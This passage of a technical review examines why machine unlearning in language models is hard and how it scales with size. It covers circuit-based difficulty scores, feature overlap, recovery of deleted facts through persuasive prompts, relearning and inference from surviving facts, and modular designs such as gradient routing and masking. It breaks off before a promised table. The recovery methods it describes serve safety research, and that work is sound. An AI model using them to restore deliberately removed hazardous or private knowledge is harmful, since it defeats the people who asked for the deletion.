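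The experiment can't separate the effect of similar content from the effect of shared training. The model learned all the invented authors in the same short fine-tuning run and the same question format, but knew the real authors from pretraining. Unlearning may therefore have partly undone the fine-tuning as a whole. Including a group of invented chemical compounds in the same fine-tuning would help distinguish the two effects. If answers about the compounds got worse by as much as answers about the other invented authors, shared content would not be the reason.

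Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for the source of difficulty in a model's circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between model components that matter for a given answer. To find it, an experimenter estimates how much the answer's probability would change if each connection carried different information. Cheng and colleagues first ran an optimisation to pick out TOFU questions that were especially easy or especially hard to unlearn, and extracted a typical circuit for each group. They then scored every other question by comparing its circuit with these two:

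difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy circuit) ÷ [(1 − similarity to easy circuit) + (1 − similarity to hard circuit)]

A question whose circuit has a similarity of 0.9 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one gets 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, which marks it as fairly easy. The score requires no unlearning of the question itself. They used it to assemble an easy and a hard forget set and unlearned each with the same settings as TOFU's default set. In this table of averages, the forgetting score is 100 minus the word overlap with the correct answers:

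| Forget set | Forgetting | Retained authors | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

The hard set lowered the forgetting score by 14.1 points, and the easy set raised it by 3.3. In many comparisons of model sizes, less forgetting came with less damage, which weaker unlearning could explain. The hard set reduced forgetting but slightly increased damage, which is better evidence that something about the questions made them hard.

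The circuits for easy questions repeatedly used a small number of connections in the early and middle layers. The circuits for hard questions used a wider variety of connections, with more in late layers and close to the output. Cheng and colleagues infer that hard facts have redundant and entangled representations. Disrupting a few connections is enough to remove a fact that depends only on them, but removing one spread over many connections requires coordinated changes that may affect other answers.

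This result is partly circular, because the hard circuit comes from questions that had already resisted unlearning. The score still predicted difficulty for methods other than the one used to select those questions, with a drop of 18.3 points for NPO. But Cheng and colleagues report a single starting score rather than one for each set, so the model may have learned the hard questions more firmly before unlearning. They also didn't measure how much the circuits of forgotten and retained questions overlap, which would be the most direct evidence of entanglement.

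Two measures of difficulty can disagree about which facts are hard. Cheng and colleagues compared their score with an earlier one, which counts a fact as hard if small random changes to the parameters barely affect its probability. The two had a correlation of −0.27, so facts that were hard by one measure tended to be slightly easier by the other. No one has shown that well-connected names in a graph correspond to widely spread circuits. If they did, it would be puzzling that gradient ascent affected the best-connected facts most in one study, while a closely related method had difficulty removing the most widely spread facts in the other.

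### Why a larger model might have less overlap

Larger models are usually wider, meaning that their hidden representations contain more numbers. The extra width should let them keep different pieces of knowledge further apart. This argument rests on superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property that the model represents, such as "this text is about France", and it corresponds to a direction in the space of representations. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that a small network can fit five features into it by arranging them as a pentagon. This works when features rarely occur together, but it causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

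The overlap between two features is the product of their directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions are identical. For n features in m dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be less than

(n − m) ÷ [m × (n − 1)]

The pentagon reaches this limit, with an average squared overlap of 3/8, or 0.375. With a third dimension, the limit for five features would fall to 2/12, or about 0.17. When there are far more features than dimensions, the limit is close to 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the limit.

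Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for this pattern in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. They also estimated, from another family of models, that the number of parameters grows with about the 2.5th power of width. By that estimate, a model with ten times as many parameters would be about 2.5 times as wide and have about 60% less overlap.

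However, Liu and colleagues measured output-layer vectors, which represent tokens such as "Paris" rather than facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Vectors pointing in random directions would also produce the 1/m pattern, so it reveals little about how a model organises what it has learned. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the theory assumes features are spread roughly evenly in all directions. It treats the theory's agreement with real models as a reason to test whether interference predicts the effect of width.

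### Overlap between stored facts

The closest thing to a direct measurement on facts comes from research on knowledge editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, treat part of each layer as a lookup table. A phrase such as "the capital of France" produces a key, and multiplying the key by a weight matrix gives a value that leads to the answer. An edit changes the matrix so that one key gives a new value. Because all keys use the same matrix, the edit can also change the values of other facts:

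change to fact j = p × change to the edited fact

Here p is the overlap between the two keys after they are rescaled to vary equally in all directions. If p is zero, fact j does not change. If p is 0.05, 5% of the intended change spills over to fact j. These spillovers add up with each edit, which is why models often break down after dozens or hundreds of edits.

Hu and colleagues computed the overlap p between pairs of facts in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama families. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped much more. In larger models, the values clustered more tightly around zero, so facts generally overlapped less.

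This supports the view that representational entanglement falls with size, at least for a typical pair of facts. An unlearning method such as gradient ascent could still behave differently, because it changes many layers over many steps, while the formula describes a single-step edit to one matrix. The rare pairs with high overlap may also matter more than the typical ones, since a developer removing hazardous biology will worry most about damaging the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

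### Why extra width may not reduce entanglement

A wider model may use its extra room to represent more things. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied this in a small artificial model. Below a critical width, the model represented only some of the features, and widening it added more. Above that width, it represented every feature, and its errors shrank in inverse proportion to the width. If language models are below the critical width for rare facts, a larger model will store facts that a smaller one leaves out, and the overlap between any two facts need not fall much.

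*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) questions whether models of different sizes have the same features. It describes two models that predict text equally well, one with half as many neurons as the other. If both had learned the same features, the smaller model would have to represent twice as many per neuron, which works only if the features occur more rarely. But how often a feature occurs depends on the training data, which is the same for both models. So either the two models have different features or the theory of superposition needs changing. This argument gives reason to doubt that features are comparable across model sizes, as comparisons of overlap assume.

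Larger models may also have more links between facts, even if each pair of facts overlaps less. A larger model contains more information about any given subject and can combine it. If unlearning removes the direct answer to "What is the capital of France?", a small model may have nothing else to use, but a large one may still be able to infer the answer from where the French parliament meets and where the president lives. Kwon and colleagues suggest that larger models store information in more places, which could also provide extra routes to a fact. Such routes would make the fact harder to suppress and easier to restore, regardless of how much the representations overlap.

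No study covered here measured such links at several model sizes. Shah and colleagues compute the distance-weighted score from the prompt and the source text, so it is the same for every model and can't show a trend with size. The score might predict recall better at some sizes than at others, but their regression has no term for that. Cheng and colleagues report how the running time of their method grows with model size, but not whether the circuits for the same facts become more spread out.

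*Beyond Data Filtering* trained models with 8 to 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, using selective gradient masking to confine Spanish to a reserved part of each model. When some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, less of it leaked into the rest of the model as model size increased. Larger models may therefore separate knowledge more easily when trained to do so. However, these models are tiny, and English and Spanish share far fewer words than biology and medicine do.

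If overlap does fall with size in ordinary models, that would help explain two earlier findings. Unlearning a fixed set of facts in a larger model should do less damage to everything else, which fits the higher utility that Di Gennaro and colleagues found in larger Qwen models. The unlearning should also spread less to other forms of the same facts, and so be less complete, which fits the biographies that larger models kept in Krishnan and colleagues' study.

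This is still a conjecture, because the measurements of overlap and the unlearning experiments come from different models. Testing it would require models of several sizes from one family, such as Pythia. An experimenter would measure how much the questions to be unlearned overlap with other wordings of the same facts and with unrelated facts, then make every model unlearn the questions to the same degree. If the conjecture is right, the overlap should predict how much each model loses of the other wordings and of the unrelated facts.

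## Whether the size trends extend to much larger models

None of the size comparisons described so far went above 14 billion parameters. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, unlearned facts in models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but they tested only one size from each of two families, so their results can't show a trend with size. Companies now offer models far larger than any of these. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and has published its weights and size. xAI released Grok 4 the same month and has not published its size, but the research institute Epoch AI has estimated how much computation its training took.

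| Study or model | Parameters | Operations to train the largest model, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20M to 210M | |
| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | 0.5B to 7B | 8 × 10²³ |
| Shah and colleagues | 2.7B to 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B to 14B | |
| Wang and colleagues | 27B and 31B | |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion, of which 32B work on each token | 3 × 10²⁴ |
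| Grok 4 | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Except for Grok 4, the figures in the last column come from a common rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters used for each token and the number of training tokens. Meta trained LLaMA-2-13B, the largest model in the work by Shah and colleagues, on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Training Kimi K2 took about 19 times as much computation, and training Grok 4 took about 3,200 times as much. The 7B Qwen model took more computation than LLaMA-2-13B despite being about half its size, because its developers trained it on far more text.

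Kimi K2 has 77 times as many total parameters as LLaMA-2-13B, but only 2.5 times as many active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. This is because Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains several hundred blocks of hidden units, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. All the experts can store knowledge, but most are inactive for any given token.

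The size comparisons all used dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Unlearning could work differently in a mixture-of-experts model. The forget loss directly changes only the experts that process the forget-set text, and training might lower that loss by changing the router so that it sends the text to other experts. The fact would then remain in an expert that the router no longer uses for the usual questions. So neither Kimi K2's total parameter count nor its active parameter count clearly places it on a curve fitted to dense models.

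### Reasons to extend the trends

In October 2025, Shah and Le posted the first version of a paper in which they asked unlearned models the same questions directly and in persuasive wording, for example from someone claiming to be an official. They expressed "cautious optimism" that scale may help. In the revised version, by Shah and colleagues, larger models show less relative recovery on Harry Potter questions under both unlearning methods.

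The wider argument for extrapolation is that some properties of language models change very regularly with size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example, in which OpenAI fitted a curve to the prediction loss of small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. If the outcome of unlearning changed as regularly with size, tests on small models might be enough.

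But prediction loss is an average over a great deal of text, and OpenAI trained its small models by the same methods as the large one. Unlearning experiments, by contrast, test a few hundred facts, and the strength of the unlearning procedure often varies with model size. Shah and colleagues also tested only four models, too few for most of their correlations with size to be statistically significant.

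Their Harry Potter trend also depends on how they measure recovery. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the "official" wording raised recall by 16.3, 16.3, 17.0 and 15.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. But relative recovery fell from 3.8 to 1.0, because recall on the direct questions rose from 4.3% to 16%. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the relative trend would suggest that persuasion hardly works, while the trend in points would suggest another gain of about 16 points.

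Shah and Le warned that the trend might reverse or level off, and they had tested no models near 70 billion parameters. The revised version reports that the trend reversed within the tested range on questions about senators, where larger models recovered relatively more after WHP. Shah and colleagues now call it an open question whether their size trends extend to the largest models.

### A power law above its ceiling

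A curve that fits well can still predict impossible scores for larger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured recall in the Qwen models before unlearning, and the scores rose as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.269. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the score by about 1.86 (10^0.269). But the score can't exceed 1, and it was already close to that limit at 7B.

Suppose that the fitted score at 7B was 0.95. The power law would then pass the maximum score of 1 at about 8.5 billion parameters and reach 1.77 at 70 billion and 3.6 at a trillion. If the logarithm of s/(1 − s), where s is the score, instead rises linearly with the logarithm of size, a curve through the same end points stays below 1 and predicts 0.996 at 70 billion parameters and 0.9998 at a trillion. Four points between 0.5B and 7B may not be enough to choose between the two curves, but the power law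 is ruled out because the score cannot exceed 1.

The same exercise works on the scores after unlearning, which are more relevant to resistance. This table extends each published fit to a trillion parameters:

| Method and measure | R² | Fitted score at 7B | Extrapolated score at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, original questions | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| SimNPO, reworded questions | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
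| SimNPO, utility | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| MASC, original questions | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| MASC, reworded questions | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MASC, utility | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.32 |

The two curves that fit closely reach 1, the highest possible utility, at about 170 billion parameters and give impossible values beyond that. The recall curves stay within the possible range but fit poorly, and on reworded questions one method's curve rises while the other's falls. All six curves cover a fourteenfold range of sizes, and a trillion parameters is 143 times the top of that range.

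Scores can also jump between sizes. Before any fine-tuning on the invented authors, the four Qwen models, from smallest to largest, scored 0.198, 0.193, 0.384 and 0.425 on the original questions. Someone who had tested only the 0.5B and 1.5B models would have predicted no growth, but the score nearly doubled at the next size.

### What changes along with size

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than parameter count, most obviously in training data, and a size trend combines the effects of all these differences. Meta trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took four to five times as much computation as training the older LLaMA-2-13B. When Shah and colleagues put direct questions to the two models after unlearning, the 8B model recalled at least as much as the 13B model for both subjects and both methods. The difference was largest for senators after WHP,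 where the 8B model recalled 38.0% and the 13B model 30.3%. Plotting the trend against training compute instead of parameters would reverse the order of these two models.

A model trained on more text is also exposed to each fact more often. A fact that appears once in every 100 billion tokens would appear 20 times in 2 trillion tokens of training text and 155 times in the 15.5 trillion used to train Kimi K2. The work on invented biographies and OLMo-7B found that how often a fact appears can affect unlearning even at a fixed model size, so an apparent effect of size could be an effect of repetition. Fine-tuning every model on the same invented facts removes this difference in exposure.

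Another factor is post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and decline certain requests. If two models store the same private detail, the one trained more to refuse will show lower residual recall. If developers give their largest models more post-training, those models could look easier to unlearn even if the unlearning procedure removed nothing extra.

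Experimenters may also use a different unlearning procedure on large models because these take more memory to train. To save memory, they often freeze a model's weights and train a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. Wang and colleagues compared this with updating every weight in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They scored how far unlearning had weakened the facts that support a deleted one, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that every route to the fact is broken. When they trained only on the deleted facts with gradient ascent, the score was 0.80 with full updates and 0.11 with LoRA. With an added retain loss, it was 0.84 with full updates and −0.64 with LoRA, because the model had become more confident in the supporting facts. If small models received full updates and large ones LoRA, researchers could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

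### Inferring a deleted fact from others

If larger models can infer a deleted fact more easily, it matters which supporting facts survive unlearning. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family. Suppose a model has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but still answers that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone can then deduce the deleted fact using the data set's rules. They call a fact deeply unlearned only if it cannot be deduced from the remaining facts.

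This is a stricter goal than matching a model retrained without the forget set. If the forget set contains only the sentence about Camila and Wyatt, the retrained model still learns the two supporting facts, and a capable one may infer the relationship from them. An unlearned model that draws the same inference meets the usual standard, but it fails a person who wants the relationship kept private. The two goals could move further apart as models grow, since a larger retrained model would be able to infer more.

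To measure deep unlearning, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules that link the relationships. For each target, they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal leaves no way to deduce it. In the example, removing the target and either supporting fact is enough. In the full family network, deleting one relationship can require removing more than ten facts. They then unlearned 55 relationships, one at a time, training each model only on the target.

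The table shows the share of all other facts that a model kept after a method removed at least 80% of such a set. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | WHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
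| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method deleted a single relationship without losing more than a fifth of the other facts. The larger models lost less with every method except WHP. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related, so unlearning one fact naturally affects the right related ones.

There is little evidence for that explanation. The four models come from different families, and the result depends partly on the measure. When Wu and colleagues instead capped the loss of other facts at 20%, the task vector method removed 49% and 61% of the necessary facts in the small models and 58% and 48% in the large ones, so it worked no better in the large models. Their explanation also fits poorly with the finding of Krishnan and colleagues that unlearning spread less to related text in larger models.

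Real knowledge seldom follows fixed rules. A supporting fact may make the deleted fact likely without proving it, and the model may be unsure of the supporting fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* therefore queries the unlearned model about many possible relationships, records its confidence in each, and gives the ones it accepts to a stronger language model, which judges whether they reveal the deleted fact. Tests that queried only the deleted fact overestimated how well unlearning had worked. Even supporting facts in which the model had low confidence could reveal the deleted fact.

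Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on larger models. For each model, they chose the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths, which are chains of other facts that together imply the target. For example, the facts that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and Ginny's father together imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The 27B Qwen model contained about 32 usable paths per target, and the 31B Gemma model about 28. These counts describe unusually well-connected facts, because the targets were chosen for having the most paths.

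The score mentioned earlier defines a path's strength as the model's lowest confidence in any of its supporting facts. If a model's confidence in two supporting facts is 0.9 and 0.8, the path's strength starts at 0.8. If unlearning lowers those values to 0.7 and 0.6, the strength falls to 0.6, and the path's score is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25. If the model answers wrongly about either fact, the path is broken and its score is 1.

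Wang and colleagues compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they could find, and the targets with a "minimum cut". The cut is the set of supporting facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal breaks every path they found. If 20 paths all pass through one fact, removing that fact is enough. Each cell below gives the path score, followed by the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same:

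| Method and model | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Qwen 27B | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Gradient ascent, Gemma 31B | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| NPO with retain loss, Qwen 27B | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| NPO with retain loss, Gemma 31B | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

Unlearning only the targets left many paths usable, especially in Gemma. Adding all the supporting facts broke nearly every path, but gradient ascent then severely damaged Gemma, whose score on a reasoning test also fell to zero. Using the minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left more paths usable. Deleting more facts was also harder. In Qwen, the average path score with the minimum cut fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, perhaps because the search found a smaller share of the paths for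 the extra targets.

Qwen and Gemma are nearly the same size, but unlearning the targets alone, using gradient ascent and a retain loss, gave a path score of 0.84 in Qwen and 0.11 in Gemma. Differences that large between model families would hide any moderate effect of size.

The paths are difficult to find. Wang and colleagues found paths for 76% of the targets using the entities in Gemma's answers, and for 93% when they also decoded entities from its hidden representations. Developers who build a forget set by questioning a model will therefore miss some paths, and may miss more in a larger model if it contains more of them.

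In all three studies, the reasoning happens outside the unlearned model. Fixed rules, a stronger model or a count of surviving paths determines whether the deleted fact can be inferred. This is a suitable test of what a determined attacker could infer by combining facts they collect. It doesn't measure how often the unlearned model itself would combine those facts and state the deleted one when asked, although that ability is the most likely to grow with size.

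### Trends that reversed

A trend can reverse once models can do something that smaller ones can't. The best-documented case comes from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then rose again on six of the tasks, and kept falling on only four.

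In one of these tasks, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the result. Good bets win and bad ones lose in the examples it is shown, but in the test questions a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models perform such tasks more or less at random, medium-sized ones pick up a misleading shortcut (here, judging the bet by its result), and the largest manage the intended task. A researcher who had tested only small and medium models would have predicted that larger ones would do even worse.

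Unlearning could follow a similar path. Suppose that deleting a fact stops a model from stating it only up to some size, above which the model can rebuild the fact from other facts. Residual recall would stay flat as models grew to that size and then rise, and results from the smaller models would give no sign of the change.

Research on adversarial attacks gives another reason not to rely on size alone. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude. Without special defences, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Training on examples of attacks made models more resistant, and it was more effective in larger models. These experiments didn't involve unlearning, but by analogy, a larger model may not resist attempts to recover unlearned facts unless its developers train it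 to.

### An adequate test

A convincing experiment would need one family of models with at least six sizes, spread over two orders of magnitude. The sizes could be 0.3, 0.75, 1.9, 4.7, 12 and 30 billion parameters, each about 2.5 times the last. Training all of them on the same 600 billion tokens would keep the data constant and take about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, by the rule of thumb above. Adding a control model at each size would double that to about an eighth of what Kimi K2 took, which a large company could afford.

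The training text would include invented people whose details each appear a fixed number of times, such as once, ten or a hundred. Only some of these details should be inferable from others, so that comparing them with the rest shows the effect of inference. The control model at each size would be trained on the supporting facts but not on the details to be deleted, so its answers would show how much a model of that size can infer.

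The experimenter should then bring models of every size to the same level of forgetting, tuning the learning rate and number of steps separately for each model. That level could be the point where unlearning has closed 80% of the gap between a model's original recall and its control's. If the original model answers 90% of direct questions correctly and the control answers 10%, unlearning would stop when the model answers 26%. The experimenter would also record how many steps each model needed.

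At that point, the experimenter would test recall with reworded questions and text completion, and count the supporting paths that survive. They would also measure how much training the model needs to relearn the removed knowledge compared with the control, how much of it returns when the weights are rounded, and how much other knowledge, related and unrelated, was damaged.

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in score between two model sizes would take roughly 120 runs at each size if scores varied between runs as much as Di Gennaro and colleagues found for MASC on Llama 2. SimNPO's scores varied so little that a few runs would be enough.

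Before unlearning the largest model, the experimenter should publish a forecast for each measure, with a margin of error and a type of curve that stays within the measure's possible range. OpenAI did something similar when it registered predictions of GPT-4's scores on a programming test before training had finished. Forecasting from 12 to 30 billion parameters is fairly easy, so it would also be worth forecasting from only the smaller models. If a curve fitted to the three smallest models, the largest of which has 1.9 billion parameters, badly missed the result at 30 billion, there would be little reason to trust a curve extended from 13 billion to a trillion.

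## Modular memory and what it would have to show

After testing four unlearned models, Shah and Le (2025) suggested in *The Limits of Obliviate* that robust unlearning may need "modular memory systems" or "causal isolation of knowledge components" rather than larger versions of existing designs. None of the four models had a modular design, so the experiments didn't test this suggestion.

A modular memory keeps some knowledge in a part of the system that a developer can delete separately. This part may be a group of parameters inside the network or a database outside it. Deleting the part is easy, but it is hard to train the system so that the knowledge ends up only there.

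### Six tests

A modular design would have to pass six tests to show that it solves the problem:

1. **Prompting.** After deletion, the model answers questions about the deleted material no better than a control that never trained on it.
2. **Relearning.** The model needs as much further training as the control to learn the material again.
3. **General ability.** The model is as capable as an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation.
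4. **Rebuilding.** What remains of the system can't reconstruct the deleted knowledge, for example by combining other facts.
5. **Unforeseen requests.** Deletion works for material that nobody had singled out before training.
6. **Size.** The other results hold or improve over at least a tenfold range of model sizes.

The relearning test is needed because prompting can miss suppressed knowledge. The model's ability also needs to be measured, because confining knowledge to one part of the model may waste capacity, and a model that has learned little also has little to delete. The rebuilding test, like deep unlearning, is stricter than a comparison with the control. People tend to make privacy requests after the model has been trained, so the requests are usually unforeseen.

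### Routing what a network learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parameters each piece of training text can change. Gradient routing blocks or weakens the error signal at chosen points as it passes back through the network, depending on the text. If a is the output of a hidden unit and m is the mask for the current text, the unit passes on

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

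where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no error signal back through. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. With m at 1, the parameters behind the unit learn as usual. With m at 0, they learn nothing through that unit.

To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues add extra hidden units to some layers before training. When the model trains on chosen words from the forget set, they lower the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the extra units do most of the learning. After training, they delete the extra units and briefly fine-tune the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

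Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. They compared the result with RMU and with a control trained only on the other stories, then retrained each model on 64 stories from the forget set. The control resisted retraining best. Retraining undid most of RMU's effect, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for gradient routing's general loss of ability. The method therefore fails the relearning test in this experiment. It also fails the ability test, because the model got worse at the retained stories in proportion to how much text they routed.

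When only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing outperformed filtering both before and after the retraining. This is useful when labels are incomplete, but filtering left the unlabelled stories in the training data, so the filtered model was no longer a control that had never seen the material.

Combining gradient routing with RMU gave more durable forgetting than either did alone. Modular training may therefore help prepare models for ordinary unlearning. Consistent with this, Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning did less collateral damage in models whose biology knowledge was more separate.

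Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on general web text. They routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those units, they fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and then retrained it on two biology examples. The table shows how far the prediction loss rose above its original level:

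| Test text | Right after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology text from WMDP | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| The same text, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deletion at first hurt the model's predictions on general text even more than on biology. The repair fixed nearly all of the general damage but left some of the damage to biology, including on words the experimenters hadn't routed. The lasting effect is modest. A rise of 0.18 in loss means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 17%. The comparison also doesn't include a model of the same size that never saw biology.

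An experiment on images comes closest to the rebuilding test. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. They trained the first half of these numbers to encode the digits 0 to 4 and the second half to encode 5 to 9. A new decoder, trained to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone, produced nearly the same blur for all the digits from 0 to 4, so the second half held little information about them.

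The same experiment shows why a never-trained control may fail the rebuilding test. A network trained on only five of the digits still produced codes with enough information to reconstruct the other five accurately. A system can therefore use skills it learned elsewhere to represent material it never saw. Those skills might help it with a scientific procedure that follows from general principles, but they wouldn't help it guess where an invented person worked.

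### Do the shared parameters still learn it?

The main objection to these designs is that most of the network remains shared. Any unlabelled text about the unwanted subject can change the shared parameters, which will therefore still absorb knowledge of it. A developer with labels good enough to route the text could leave it out of training instead.

Cloud and colleagues reply that the removable part also learns from unlabeled text, an effect they call absorption. They suggest that routed text first creates useful features in the removable part, and that these features then help predict related, unrouted text. This would leave smaller errors to correct, so the rest of the network would be under less pressure to learn the same features.

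Their best illustration uses a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the error signal reach only one of the numbers in the model's hidden representations in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number represented a broader subject than "California" alone. The output tokens most closely aligned with it included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the error signal for those words.

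*Beyond Data Filtering* measured absorption more directly, using selective gradient masking on English and Spanish stories. It defines leakage by comparison with ordinary models that saw different amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After deletion, the 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

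This is good evidence that the shared parameters learned far less than the objection predicts. But they did learn something, and other measurements are less clear. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did, as absorption predicts, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the shared parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* suggests that the direction of the updates may matter more than their size, but leaves this for later work.

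How much of the network is shared also matters. Two variants of masking let biology articles update some of the parameters that remained after deletion. These variants predicted other subjects better than full masking did, but they balanced removing biology against keeping everything else less well than either full masking or filtering. Absorption therefore reduces the problem of shared parameters, but sharing more of them can still do harm.

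### Experts that a developer can leave out

Developers can also build a removable part by giving each subject its own expert, a block of hidden units that runs only on text from that subject. A developer removes the subject by switching off its expert. DEMix, a design from 2021, uses one expert per subject in each layer, and its designers found that removing a subject's experts made the model behave roughly like one that hadn't trained on that subject.

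Cloud and colleagues tested a version of DEMix on the forest stories, with one expert for the forget set and one for everything else. The method worked only when every forest story was labelled. When some lacked labels, removing the forget expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories. The other expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories as well as the much larger retain set, so it was better at stories of every kind.

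This result supports the idea of absorption, because the forget expert never runs on unlabelled text and so can't reduce the errors there. It also means the objection about shared knowledge applies fully to strictly separate experts. Even with full labels, the DEMix model was less resistant to retraining than the control.

SISA, also from 2021, separates knowledge more thoroughly by avoiding shared parameters. It divides the training data into slices, trains an independent model on each, and combines their outputs. Dropping a model removes everything that appeared only in its slice. The remaining system is equivalent to a control never trained on that material, so it automatically passes the prompting and relearning tests. It can also handle unforeseen requests, since every document belongs to some slice. But each model learns from only part of the data, which makes the general ability test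 hard to pass. Dropping a model to erase one person also discards everyone else who appeared only in that slice.

### What masking deletes, and what it stored

*Beyond Data Filtering* provides the strongest relearning result for a removable part inside the network, using 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. The study used selective gradient masking to confine biology knowledge to a few attention heads and hidden units, then deleted these by setting their parameters to zero. It compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

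The study then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Model | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Masking and deletion | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, deletion worked about as well as never training on biology, and took seven times as long to undo as RMU. To check whether this was only because the masked model was worse at everything, the study stopped training the two filtered models early, when they predicted general text only as well as the masked one did. The masked model still took about as long to recover biology as the weakly filtered model. Its loss fell faster at first, which the study takes as a sign that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only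 superficially.

The study measured prediction loss rather than answers to prompts, because models this small are poor at answering questions about biology. Before measuring the loss, it trained a small correction to the model's output scores, to avoid mistaking a few extremely low probabilities for lost knowledge. The loss had risen on a wide range of biology tokens rather than jumping on a few.

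Masking came closer to the ability test than gradient routing did. The next table converts each model's final loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. A negative figure means that it would have needed more:

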